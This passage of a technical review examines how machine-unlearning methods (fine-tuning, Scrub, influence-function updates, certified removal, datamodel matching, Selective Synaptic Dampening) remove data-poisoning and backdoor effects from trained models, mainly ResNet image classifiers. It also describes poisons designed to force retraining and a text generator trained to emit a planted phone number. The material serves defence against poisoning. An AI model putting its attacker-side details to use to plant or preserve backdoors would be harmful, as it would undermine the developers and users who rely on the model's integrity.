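The original model also scored 2.8%, so ordinary fine-tuning had no measurable effect. Noisy fine-tuning removed most of the trace and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The same method did worse on GPT-2. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it lowered detection from 14.3% to 11.0%, but accuracy was 81.4%, seven points below retraining. Scrub lowered detection to 13.0% with a similar loss of accuracy.

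A method can fail this test without leaving the developer a misbehaving model, because the noise never caused misbehaviour. The result is most clearly a failure by the privacy standard, but a faint trace of random noise may not matter to someone removing a backdoor.

That difference may also explain conflicting results on Selective Synaptic Dampening. Both Goel and colleagues and Schoepf and Foster had found it effective against backdoors, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a range of settings on the noise poisons and none worked. They attribute the conflict to their attacks being more adversarial. This could be true of Witches' Brew, on which dampening also failed, but random noise is not adversarial. A more likely reason is that the noisy images, unlike stamped ones, share no pattern, so dampening has no small group of weights to find.

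Hsu and colleagues found that the same eight methods left traces of deleted clean data. Some unlearned models still recognised slightly altered copies of deleted images that a retrained model misclassified. NegGrad+ came close to retraining on the usual measures of accuracy, but its model relearned the deleted images in one epoch, while the retrained model needed about 17.

### Two explanations for the failures

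Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisons move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more training than the cap allows. To test this, they used a clean ResNet-18 to turn each CIFAR-10 image into a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a logistic regression model to classify the lists. Removing 384 poisons from the training data changed the logistic regression's weights much more than removing 384 random clean images, for both indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

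They also suggest that poisons may push the weights in a direction at right angles to the gradients of clean images, in which case training on clean images cannot push the weights back. The evidence comes from linear regression on artificial data. Each of the 10,000 examples had 1,000 coordinates, the first 50 with a variance of 1 and the other 950 with a variance of 0.0001.

The team added 1,000 indiscriminate poisons and computed the change in weights needed to undo them. That change was nearly at right angles to the gradients from clean data. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean examples, enough to require an equally large change, and the gradients were much more closely aligned with it. They conclude that an unlearning method has to use gradients from the poisons.

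Neither experiment shows that fine-tuning would fail if it ran for long enough. In linear regression, the gradient along a coordinate is proportional to the data's variance along it. An error in one of the 950 low-variance coordinates therefore produces a gradient 10,000 times weaker than the same error in one of the first 50. If the poisons act mainly on the low-variance coordinates, fine-tuning would correct the weights extremely slowly. But both of these simple models have a single best set of weights for the retained data, and fine-tuning and retraining both eventually converge to it.

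In a deep network, many sets of weights can fit the same retained images. Some of them may still misclassify the Witches' Brew target, and fine-tuning can settle permanently on one of these. The simple models cannot reproduce this failure.

The explanation about direction also fits poorly with the ResNet-18 results. The linear experiment used indiscriminate poisons, but on ResNet-18, fine-tuning on clean images worked best against this type of poison, recovering at least 80% of the lost accuracy.

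### Whether the cap decides the result

A limit of ten epochs could make a slow but effective unlearning method appear to fail. Some results support this objection. Against indiscriminate poisoning, fine-tuning was still improving when it reached the limit, gaining 0.2 to 0.4 points over the last two epochs. With noisy fine-tuning on ResNet-18, the share of noise poisons detected fell from 2.0% after six epochs to 1.5% after ten.

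Other methods had stopped improving. Scrub gained almost nothing against indiscriminate poisoning after the sixth epoch, and last-layer retraining left detection of the noise poisons at about 2.6% no matter how long it ran.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested a longer run in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained ResNet-18 for 300 epochs and allowed 100 epochs for unlearning clean images that are unusual for their class. Even then, plain fine-tuning failed to make the model forget the images, but it did better with a penalty on large weights. More time alone may therefore not be enough, although nobody has run the same comparison on Witches' Brew.

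One column in the indiscriminate results is also unclear. It lists the accuracy of retraining as 87.04% after two epochs and 89.24% after ten, without explaining what these figures mean. If they come from training from scratch for only that long, retraining would fit within the cap and beat every unlearning method in the table. But reaching 87% in two epochs would be remarkably fast for a ResNet-18, so the column may describe something else.

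### Simpler attacks in MUBox

The results in *MUBox* are more encouraging. Its experiments also used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with every poison known, but the attacks were simpler and involved more images. In one, the attacker stamped a 4×4-pixel patch on 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and labelled them all "airplane". Most of the 20 or so methods, including Scrub, Bad Teacher and Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed this backdoor and kept ordinary accuracy high.

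Five methods failed. One, L-CODEC, made the model call almost everything an airplane, which gave a poison success rate near 100% and ordinary accuracy of 10%. Another preserved ordinary accuracy but left the poison success rate at 35%. Retraining had a poison success rate of about 10%, because a tenth of the stamped test images really were airplanes.

The successes took little computation. On a different task, removing 1,000 clean images, Scrub took 3% as long as retraining, dampening 0.8% and Bad Teacher 0.4%. All three would be well within the cap that Pawelczyk's team set, so the type of attack probably matters more than the cap. Pawelczyk's team did not test a fixed patch on images, and their title overstates their results. Several methods can remove a simple backdoor if the developer has found every poison.

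*MUBox* also swapped labels between five pairs of classes, such as airplanes with trucks and cats with frogs. With 2,500 wrong labels, Scrub and four other methods did best. Several others restored accuracy on test images but still gave the wrong labels for most of the flagged images. Dampening fixed this but lowered ordinary accuracy.

The ranking of methods changed when the number of wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero had been among the methods that failed to remove the wrong labels, but now gave the best balance between removing them and keeping ordinary accuracy. PGU, another method, had preserved accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but no longer did. A developer therefore could not safely choose a method for one attack based on results from the other.

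### What later training can bring back

A developer may train a repaired model further, for example on new data. Siddiqui and colleagues found that this can restore what unlearning appeared to remove. They selected 500 unusual airplane images from CIFAR-10 that a model tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. A model retrained without these images classified slightly under half of them correctly, and models treated with several unlearning methods scored about the same.

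The team then fine-tuned all the models for ten epochs on the retained set, which contained none of the 500 images. Accuracy on the 500 hardly changed in the retrained model, but it rose to nearly 100% in models that had gone through Scrub or been trained on random labels for the deleted images. The information was evidently still in those models' weights, and unlearning had only stopped them from using it.

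Methods that left the weights close to the original model's were the most prone to this. Adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning worked better, as did training the model to move away from its old weights, but both reduced accuracy on test images. This fits the result for noisy fine-tuning on ResNet-18, which removed more of the noise poisons' trace than any other method. But distance is only a rough guide to how a model behaves. In *MUBox*, two unlearned models were equally far from the retrained one, yet their ordinary accuracy differed by nine points.

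All the images in this experiment were clean and correctly labelled, so it doesn't show that a backdoor would return in the same way. A backdoor might not, because the other airplanes in the retained set may help a model recover the right answer for an unusual airplane, but clean images don't teach it that a cat with a white patch is an airplane.

However, recovery was weaker when the team fine-tuned on test images instead of the retained set. This suggests that seeing other airplanes doesn't fully explain the recovery, since new airplanes should then have worked as well as old ones. Fine-tuning on familiar training images seems to restore what the model learned alongside them, which could include a backdoor. A developer can check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on the retained set and measuring the poison success rate again.

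## Estimating the retrained model with influence functions

An influence-based update, unlike fine-tuning or gradient ascent, estimates the weights that retraining without the flagged set would produce and moves the model to them in one step. The result is exact for some linear models, but less reliable for deep networks and for groups of similar examples, which poisons usually form. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the retrained model, including any backdoor that undetected poisons maintain.

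### Deriving the update

Let θ stand for the model's weights and ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the total loss over the training data T. At that minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out:

Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, summing over every z in T

The developer now deletes the flagged set F, whose gradients add up to g. The gradients of all the training examples added up to zero, so those of the remaining examples add up to −g. The weights are therefore no longer at a minimum of the training loss, and the developer can compute the new gradient from the flagged examples alone.

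The developer also needs to know how far to move. This depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient changes at a constant rate, and the developer can calculate where it reaches zero. That calculation is called a Newton step:

θ_new = θ* + H⁻¹g

This formula can use either of two Hessians. The retained-data Hessian sums the curvature of the retained examples only, which is correct for the new minimum. The full-data Hessian also includes the flagged examples, even though they have been removed.

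The full-data version is the classical influence function from robust statistics, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). It measures how fast the trained weights would change if the flagged examples counted for slightly less, then extrapolates linearly to removing them entirely. The same inverse Hessian works for every flagged set, which is convenient for comparing thousands of deletions, whereas the retained-data version needs a new inverse for each set. A developer with only one flagged set therefore has less reason to prefer the full-data version.

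### An example with ten numbers

Suppose the training data are eight 0s and two 10s, and an attacker planted the 10s. The model is a single number θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The θ with the lowest total loss is the mean of the data, which is 2. Without the poisons, it would be 0.

The gradient for each number is θ − x, and each number adds 1 to the Hessian. At θ = 2, each of the eight 0s has a gradient of 2, for a total of 16, and each of the two 10s has a gradient of −8, for a total of −16. If the developer flags both poisons, g is −16. The full-data Hessian is 10, so the update gives 2 − 16/10 = 0.4. The retained-data Hessian is 8, so the update gives 2 − 16/8 = 0, the correct answer.

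If the developer flags only one poison, g is −8 and the retained-data Hessian is 9.

| | Full-data Hessian | Retained-data Hessian | Exact retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both poisons flagged | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| One poison flagged | 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

With one poison flagged, the full-data update misses the clean answer by 1.2. Only 0.09 of this is approximation error, which a better calculation would remove. The other 1.11 comes from the unfound poison and would remain even with exact retraining.

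The developer can also reduce approximation error by repeating the step. With both poisons flagged, the first full-data step ends at 0.4, where the gradients of the eight 0s add up to 3.2. A second step gives 0.4 − 3.2/10 = 0.08.

### Groups of similar examples

The full-data step fell short because it included the curvature of the two numbers, out of ten, that the developer had deleted. The error depends on the poisons' share of the curvature in the direction that the weights have to move. For a backdoor, that share can be close to 100% even when the poisons are a small part of the data, such as the 500 of 50,000 images in the airplane example.

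Suppose a linear model has one weight, w, for the white patch, and w = 1 means that the patch fully signals "airplane". Each stamped image has a loss of ½(w − 1)². Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, adds 2.5w² to the total loss. Clean images don't have the patch, so they don't affect w. Training on the 500 stamped images gives w = 500/505, or about 0.99.

If the developer flags all 500, retraining and the retained-data update both give w = 0. The full-data update divides by a curvature of 505, although the curvature after removal is only 5, so it lowers w from 0.99 to 0.98 and barely weakens the backdoor. The error is smaller with logistic loss, because its curvature falls as the model becomes confident. With the same numbers, the full-data update would remove about a quarter of w.

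Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a general formula for deleting m identical copies of one example from a linear two-class model:

retained-data effect = full-data effect / (1 − mc)

Here c is one copy's share of the curvature along its own direction. In the ten-number example above, mc is 2/10, so the full-data effect of 1.6 must be multiplied by 1.25 to give the true effect of 2. For the white patch, mc is 500/505 and the factor is 101. Koh and colleagues note that the factor is large when few examples remain in the direction of the deleted ones. A fully detected backdoor is one such case.

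They also tested the full-data version on logistic regression models trained on five real datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. From each dataset they formed 1,700 groups of training examples, each holding between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most groups contained similar examples, such as ones sharing a feature value. They then compared the predicted effect of deleting each group with the effect of actually retraining without it.

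The predictions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were often far too small. The retained-data Newton step was much more accurate on the four datasets where the team tried it, with somewhat larger errors on the hospital data. Influence functions may therefore be good enough for choosing which examples to delete, which requires only a ranking, but their updates may be too small to repair the model.

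When the team measured loss on a test example, the predictions were not always too small if deleting the group reduced that loss, as deleting poisons should. This exception matters little for an update, because the developer changes the weights themselves, and a linear model's output changes in proportion to them. When the team measured the output instead of the loss, the predictions were consistently too small.

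Koh and colleagues could not prove that either pattern holds in general, and they constructed artificial data on which the full-data prediction had the wrong sign. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a term to the approximation to account for large groups, and its predictions for linear models correlated better with the true effects.

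### Certified removal for linear models

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the retained-data update into a method with a formal guarantee. They call removal ε-certified if, for any set of possible models, the probability that the update produces a model in the set is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining does. Several of their experiments use ε = 1, which makes the factor about 2.7. They also use a weaker version that allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit.

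For least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the Newton step gives the retrained model exactly. For logistic regression it leaves a small gradient, and the direction of that gradient could reveal something about the deleted example. The method hides it with noise:

1. During training, add a random linear term to the loss, which shifts the final weights slightly. More noise allows more deletions later but can reduce accuracy.
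2. When a deletion request arrives, take a Newton step with the retained-data Hessian.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the size of the leftover gradient and add it to a running total.
4. If the total exceeds what the noise can hide, retrain from scratch and start again.

Deletion was much faster than retraining. A model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s took 15.6 seconds to train, and a deletion took 0.04 seconds. For a million photographs of scenes, the team trained only a linear classifier on the outputs of an existing network trained on public images. Training the classifier took 124 seconds, and a deletion took about half a second. With enough noise and regularisation to allow more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

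In this arrangement, the update corrects only the linear classifier. If the poisons were also in the data that trained the network underneath, their effect on that network would remain. Guo and colleagues' method does not support models with non-convex losses, which include nearly all deep networks.

A developer who has found many poisons would probably want to delete them all in one batch. The worst-case bound on the leftover gradient then grows with the square of the number of deletions, so for 500 poisons it is about 250,000 times the bound for one. If the developer deletes them one at a time and recalculates the Hessian after each, the bound is only 500 times as large. The team's actual errors were far below such bounds, but the difference shows why large groups are harder to delete.

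A second Newton step also improves the estimate. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) examined logistic regression models with as many weights as training examples. For a fixed number of deletions, the distance from the retrained weights shrank in proportion to p^−0.5 after one step and p^−1.5 after two, where p is the number of weights. In a model 100 times larger, the error would be a tenth as large after one step and a thousandth as large after two. These rates may not apply to poisons, which often make up a fixed share of the data, so their number would grow with the training set.

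Someone repairing a model does not need the noise that certification requires. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that weights close to the retrained ones are enough for purposes such as correcting mislabelled data.

### Poisons that force retraining

The running total in step 3 lets an attacker make deletions require more computation. Marchant and colleagues designed training images that raise the total as fast as possible. The attacker alters the pixels of ordinary images within a set limit, keeps the labels, and chooses the alterations that maximise the bound on the leftover gradient. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the images one by one. These poisons don't cause any misclassification, and accuracy before the deletions hardly changed.

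The table shows the average number of deletions a logistic regression model could handle before it needed retraining. Marchant and colleagues write the update with the Hessian of the full data, although Guo and colleagues define it with the Hessian of the retained data.

| Data | Ordinary images | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.2 |
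| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Motion sensor readings | 42.2 | 9.0 |

The attack was almost as effective when the attacker had no access to the developer's data and prepared the poisons on similar data. With less noise and weaker regularisation, the first poisoned deletion triggered retraining, which eliminated the saving. More noise and stronger regularisation allowed 512 poisoned deletions for the 3s and 8s, but lowered accuracy from about 95% to 92%.

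The threat is greatest for a service that must certify every deletion. A developer repairing a poisoned model does not have to rely on the running total, which is only an upper bound on the error. Guo and colleagues found that this bound was much larger than the true leftover gradient, at least for ordinary images. The developer can calculate the true gradient on the retained set and take another Newton step if it is too large. In a regularised linear model, this gradient is zero only at the retrained weights, so calculating it checks the update directly.

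An attacker might try to plant backdoor poisons that also take a lot of computation to delete. Marchant and colleagues did not test this. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped digits required much larger updates than typical ones, so poisons that differ from typical training examples may take a lot of computation to delete even if the attacker did not design them to.

### Correcting labels instead of deleting examples

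If the developer knows the true labels of the flagged images, correcting them may work better than deleting them. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, adapted the influence update for this purpose. Let g_old be the sum of the flagged examples' gradients with the wrong labels and g_new the sum with the right ones. The update is:

θ_new = θ* − H⁻¹(g_new − g_old)

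The team calls this the second-order update. A cheaper first-order update replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant, which the developer has to tune.

Correcting a group of poisoned examples avoids much of the trouble that comes with removing them. In linear and logistic regression, the curvature at given weights doesn't depend on the labels, so correcting labels leaves the full-data Hessian at those weights unchanged. In the example with ten numbers, changing both 10s to 0s gives g_new = 4 and g_old = −16, so the updated estimate is 2 − 20/10 = 0, which matches retraining exactly.

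Poisons with corrected labels also become counterexamples to the backdoor. In the white-patch model, retraining after deleting 100 of the 500 stamped images leaves w at 0.99, while retraining after relabelling them lowers it to 400/505, or 0.79. The size of the effect may differ in a real network, but its direction should be the same.

Warnecke and colleagues tested label correction on CIFAR-10 with a network of 1.8 million weights that reached 87% accuracy on clean data. They swapped 2,500 to 10,000 labels within pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, which lowered accuracy by 10% on average. They then gave every method all the wrong labels and their corrections. Because memory was limited, they applied the updates in batches of 512 images. They updated only the final, fully connected layers.

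With 2,500 wrong labels, both updates and one epoch of fine-tuning on the corrected data brought accuracy close to that of the clean model. Results worsened steadily as the number of wrong labels rose, and at 10,000 none of the three methods repaired the model adequately. The first-order update and fine-tuning took about 10 seconds, the second-order update took 20.8 seconds, and retraining took over 15 minutes. Accuracy after the updates stayed about the same when the team repeated the test with 5,000 wrong labels on networks of up to 42 million weights.

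This is weak evidence for influence functions in particular. Fine-tuning did as well with the same amount of computation, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend it alongside the first-order update. The second-order update, the only one that uses curvature, offered no clear advantage.

Another of their experiments looks more favourable and is closer to a backdoor. The team trained a text generator on *Alice in Wonderland* after inserting many copies of a sentence containing a telephone number. Given the start of the sentence, the model learned to complete it with the number. The developer again knew every copy, and both updates replaced the number with harmless text in all of them. Afterwards, the model was no more likely to produce the number than other sequences of the same length. Fine-tuning on the corrected text often left the number easy to extract. The narrow association with the white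 patch had also survived fine-tuning, but here the update removed the association.

### Why the update is less reliable in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, as in regularised logistic regression. A deep network's loss has many minima, so retraining from new random weights may end far from the current weights, and a single step from the current weights can't be used to predict where. The curvature can also be negative in some directions, and a Newton step moves the weights toward higher loss along those directions.

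In the survey *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) conclude that influence-based updates fail for models with non-convex losses. Koh and Liang report that influence functions still provide valuable information where the theory doesn't hold. The two views are compatible because Koh and Liang used influence functions for tasks such as finding errors in a dataset, where a rough ranking is useful, while an update has to change every weight by about the right amount.

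Developers also often stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, so the gradients don't cancel out. Suppose training on the ten numbers had stopped at θ = 3 instead of 2. The two poisons' gradients then add up to −14, and the retained-data update gives 3 − 14/8 = 1.25 instead of the correct 0. The developer can fix this by calculating the gradient of the retained set directly, which is 24 and gives 3 − 24/8 = 0. But this requires a pass over the whole retained set, and a real network would still have the other problems.

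The Hessian H of a large network is too big to store or invert. Warnecke and colleagues use a method from Koh and Liang that estimates H⁻¹g without writing out H. It starts with v = g and repeatedly replaces v with g + v − Hv, estimating Hv from small batches of data. This converges only if the curvature in every direction is positive and not too large. They therefore scale down the loss and add damping, which adds the same amount of curvature in every direction.

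Damping makes the steps too short. In the example with ten numbers, a damping of 2 raises the retained-data Hessian from 8 to 10 and brings back the wrong answer of 0.4. Damping shortens the step most in directions where the true curvature is low, such as those where the poisons were the main source of curvature. In the white-patch model, only a curvature of 5 remains after the developer deletes all the poisons, so a damping of 5 would halve the step and leave half of the backdoor. The same damping would make almost no difference in a direction with a curvature of several thousand.

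### Matching the predicted outputs of retraining

In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) predict the retrained model's outputs instead of calculating its weights, then fine-tune the existing model to match those outputs.

This solves a problem with methods such as Scrub, which increase the error on the flagged images without a target for each image. The error should rise a lot for some images but barely change for others, which the model can still classify because it has learned from similar images. Georgiev and colleagues found that Scrub reached the right error for different images at different times, and then often overshot it.

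The first test of the idea used the true outputs of retrained models. The model was fine-tuned on all the deleted images and a small sample of the retained ones to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the retrained model's. This took less than 5% of the computation of retraining and closely matched the retrained outputs, even on images outside the sample. A new model trained from scratch needed more than 60% of a full training run to do as well on the deleted images. The experiments used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a 17-class part of ImageNet.

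A developer who has not retrained needs a substitute for the true outputs. The team uses datamodels, which predict a model's output on an input x from the list of examples in its training set. To build one, they train many models on random parts of the data, record each model's output on x, and fit a linear regression. This gives every training example i a coefficient β_i(x), its estimated effect on the output. The predicted output after deleting the flagged set F is:

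h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summing over every i in F

where f(x) is the current model's output. Fine-tuning to match these predictions, called Datamodel Matching, came close to full retraining and did better than earlier methods based on gradients.

The reported computation excludes building the datamodels, which took between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs. Georgiev and colleagues treat this as a one-time step because the datamodels can be reused for many later deletions. They also tried TRAK, an estimator based on influence functions that needs a thousandth of the computation. Its results were worse, but still better than those of earlier methods. Even the most efficient estimators need about as much computation as training the original model, so a developer with only one repair to make would do better to retrain.

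A small experiment in the same paper helps explain why fine-tuning on the retained set is often slow. The team fitted a regularised linear regression with 400 weights to 100 artificial examples, then deleted five at random. To match the retrained model, the weights had to move almost entirely at right angles to the retained examples. Ordinary training on those examples moved the weights in these directions only through regularisation. Training that also matched the retrained model's outputs on the deleted examples was much faster.

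Pawelczyk and colleagues had given a similar explanation for why poisons are hard to remove. But the five examples deleted here were clean, so the difficulty is not specific to poisons. It can arise whenever a model has many more weights than training examples.

Backdoors may be a hard case for datamodels. If each random subset contains half the training data, it will include about 250 of the 500 stamped images, which is enough to sustain the backdoor. Nearly all the models trained on these subsets would then classify stamped images as airplanes, so the regression would give each poison a coefficient close to zero. Adding up the 500 coefficients would wrongly predict that the backdoor survives the deletion of every poison. Georgiev and colleagues found that datamodels worked well for some groups of related images, but their main experiments measured closeness to retraining and did not test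 whether an attack was gone.

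## Shrinking the weights that carry the poison

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter far more to the flagged set than to the training data as a whole. Unlike an influence update, it does not estimate where retraining would have put each weight. In Goel and colleagues' benchmark, SSD worked against the backdoor but considerably reduced ordinary accuracy, and it did nothing against label swaps.

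### The rule

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) presents the method, which was designed for privacy requests. It rests on the idea that a network uses some weights for general features and others for details of a few training examples. A face classifier needs general weights to detect that a photograph shows a person, and specialised ones to recognise a particular woman. Shrinking the specialised weights should make the network forget her but still recognise everyone else.

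To find those weights, the method needs a measure of importance. For weight i and a set of examples S, it uses

I_S(i) = the average over z in S of (∂ℓ(z, θ)/∂θ_i)²

These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum of the loss, they approximate the second derivatives, so a high value means the loss would rise sharply if the weight changed. The diagonal has only one entry per weight, so it is much easier to calculate than the full Hessian, but it leaves out interactions between weights.

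The developer could set every weight with any importance to the flagged set to zero, but that would destroy the model, because nearly all weights matter a little to any image. Foster and colleagues therefore compare each weight's importance to the flagged set F with its importance to the training data T, and shrink it in proportion to the difference:

- If I_F(i) > κ·I_T(i), multiply the weight by λ·I_T(i)/I_F(i), or by 1 if that is smaller.
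- Otherwise, leave the weight alone.

The dampening threshold κ (α in the original papers) determines which weights shrink. The second setting, λ, controls how much they shrink and is usually 1.

The method uses the full training data for comparison, rather than the retained set, because the developer can calculate the importances for the full data once and then discard the data. Importances for the retained set would need recalculating for every new flagged set. In one test, calculating the importances for the full training data took 84% of the method's computing time.

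Foster and colleagues used the method to make a ResNet-18 forget the rocket class in CIFAR-100, with κ = 10 and λ = 1. It changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 81% to zero, and accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. Fisher Forgetting, an earlier method based on the same matrix, adds noise to every weight. In the same test, it left accuracy on the other classes at about 1%.

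### Three weights

In the earlier airplane backdoor example, 500 of the 50,000 images are stamped, and 100 of those 500 are flagged. We assume that one weight responds to edges, another to wings and a third to the white patch. The numbers are invented, with κ = 10 and λ = 1.

| Weight | Importance to flagged set | Importance to training data | Ratio | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
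| Edges | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wings | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| White patch | 2 | 0.025 | 80 | 1.20 | 0.015 |

The edge weight matters a lot for the flagged images, but it also matters for all the others. Only the patch weight exceeds the threshold, so the rule shrinks it to an eightieth of its value. A stamped cat image still activates the weights for ears and fur, and these can determine the answer now that the patch weight is so small. The rule never uses the cat's true label.

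The result depends heavily on κ. At κ = 5, the wing weight would also shrink, to 0.13, and the model would get worse at recognising real airplanes. At κ = 100, no weights would shrink and the backdoor would stay.

### Why the unfound poisons do little harm

The 400 unfound poisons are still in the training data, so they raise the patch weight's importance to that data, which partly protects the weight. In the example, the 500 poisons contribute 0.02 of the 0.025, because each has an importance of 2 and they make up 1% of the images. Without the 400, the ratio would be about 220 instead of 80, but both are far above the threshold. Schoepf and Foster's *Potion* likewise explains that averaging over a large training set leaves the unfound poisons with little influence.

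The arithmetic may also explain why the method needs so few flagged poisons. The importance to the flagged set is an average, so 100 randomly chosen poisons should give about the same value as all 500. The importance to the training data includes every poison, flagged or not, so it doesn't depend on α. The ratio is therefore about the same at α = 0.2 as at α = 1, though the smaller sample makes the estimate noisier.

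The other reason is that SSD does no training. Fine-tuning and Scrub repeatedly train the model on the unfound stamped airplanes, while SSD only measures gradients on them. But other methods use further training on the retained set to restore the accuracy they lose. A developer who tried this after SSD would be training on the 400 poisons and could bring the backdoor back.

The dilution is weaker if the attacker plants more poisons. The ratio for a weight that matters only to the poisons is at most one divided by their share of the data, so the limit is 100 when they make up 1% of the data and 10 when they make up 10%. With more poisons, the developer would then have to lower κ and risk shrinking useful weights. This is not always an obstacle, since SSD removed a backdoor in the *MUBox* experiments even when 10% of the model's training images were stamped.

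### Results in the benchmark

On both CIFAR datasets, SSD restored corrected accuracy on stamped images at α = 0.1, the lowest level that Goel and colleagues tested. The results were similar with 0.2% and 2% of the data poisoned. SSD also worked well on the PCam scans when the developer had found only a small share of the poisons. The repaired model classified the poisoned training images by their true labels, so a developer could use it to suggest corrections.

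Retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 8.94 percentage points, from 90.5% to about 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, where the network was much larger, it fell by 3.25 points. The other remedies all raised retain accuracy slightly in the backdoor experiments. Every flagged image was a poison, so the method itself caused this loss. Clean images in the flagged set could increase it.

Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of the two settings at each level of α, with κ ranging from 0.1 to a million. Results depended heavily on the settings, and only a few of the combinations that kept ordinary accuracy highest also removed the backdoor. Schoepf and Foster suspect that the benchmark's score for choosing settings caused some of the largest losses of accuracy, because it rewards changing the answers on flagged images even when they are correct.

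On label swaps, no combination raised corrected accuracy above that of the unrepaired model at any α, and the attempt lowered retain accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100.

### Outliers in one attack and none in the other

Goel and colleagues suggest that a few weights carry most of the backdoor's effect, while the effect of a label swap is spread over many. To check, they calculated the ratio of importances for every weight after each attack. A few weights had extreme ratios after the backdoor attack, some around 800, while the highest ratio after the label swap was below 200.

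This makes sense because the backdoor needs only a single link from the white patch to "airplane", which clean images don't use. A cat labelled "dog" has no distinguishing mark, so the model processes it with the same weights as thousands of correctly labelled cats. Shrinking those weights would damage the model's ability to recognise cats.

The histograms are weaker evidence than they seem because the CIFAR-10 swap involved ten times as many images as the backdoor, which by itself lowers the highest possible ratio. This difference in size can't fully explain SSD's failure, however, because SSD also failed on the CIFAR-100 swap, which involved the same share of the data as the backdoor.

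The value of 800 also exceeds the limit of 100 that applies when poisons make up 1% of the data, possibly because software often averages the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. If 1% of a batch is poisoned, the average contains 1% of the poisons' gradient, and the square contains only 0.01% of its square. Unfound poisons would then have even less influence than in the example above.

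### A steadier measure of importance

Schoepf and Foster attribute much of the lost accuracy to errors in estimating importance. Suppose a useful weight has an importance of 0.012 to the flagged set and 0.010 to the training data. The ratio is 1.2, so the rule should leave the weight alone. If the second estimate comes out at 0.001 by mistake, the ratio becomes 12, and the rule shrinks the weight to a twelfth of its value. Such errors are likely when the denominator is small, and a large network has many weights with small importances.

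Their remedy modifies an earlier variant of SSD. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) replaced the Fisher diagonal with a measure that needs no labels. It takes the model's output f(x), a list with one number for each class, and calculates how much the squared length of this list would change if a weight changed slightly. The new version, called XLF, uses the length without squaring it:

Ω(i) = the average over x of |∂‖f(x)‖ʷ/∂θ_i|, with w = 2 in the older version and w = 1 in XLF

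By the chain rule, the derivative of ‖f(x)‖² is 2‖f(x)‖ times the derivative of ‖f(x)‖, so squaring gives more influence to images with large outputs. If two images are equally sensitive to a weight but one has an output ten times as long, that image counts ten times as much in the older version and the same in XLF. Schoepf and Foster simulated random outputs and found that squaring the length produced more extreme importance values than using the length itself (w = 1). Cubing the length or taking its square root also produced heavier tails.

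### A search that watches the flagged poisons

The second change concerns how the developer chooses κ. As κ falls, the rule shrinks more weights. At first little happens, then the model stops giving the attacker's answer on the flagged images, and if κ falls further the model starts to lose ordinary accuracy. Schoepf and Foster use the second stage as a signal to stop. The search works as follows:

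1. Calculate the importances for the training data and the flagged set.
2. Choose a high κ, so that the rule selects very few weights.
3. Shrink the selected weights of the original model and count how many flagged images still receive the attacker's label.
4. If the share is above 20% of what it was before the repair, lower κ and try again. Otherwise, stop.

The method does not check accuracy on other data, which may contain undetected poisons. It assumes that serious damage begins only after the trigger's effect is gone.

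In the airplane example, the poisoned model classifies nearly all of the 100 flagged images as airplanes. About ten of them really are airplanes, so a perfect repair would leave about ten with that label. The search stops once fewer than 20 have it, which leaves a margin. When Schoepf and Foster set the limit below 10%, the search damaged the model so that it misclassified real airplanes, and when they set it at 50% or higher, the search stopped before removing the backdoor.

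On CIFAR-10, trying one value of κ took about 0.2 seconds, because the importances don't change between tries. An average search needed more than 30 tries. The whole repair took 11.3 seconds, about 8% of the retraining time. On CIFAR-100, calculating the importances took more than 65 seconds and each try took about one second.

### What "healed" means

Schoepf and Foster report the percentage of poison "healed", which is a repaired model's accuracy on stamped test images divided by the accuracy of a model retrained without any poisons. If the retrained model classifies 90% of these images correctly and the repaired model classifies 81% correctly, the repair scores 90%. A poisoned model scores above zero even before repair because it already classifies some stamped images correctly. The table gives averages over all the CIFAR experiments with at least 10% of the poisons flagged.

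| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining | 40.7% | +0.04 |
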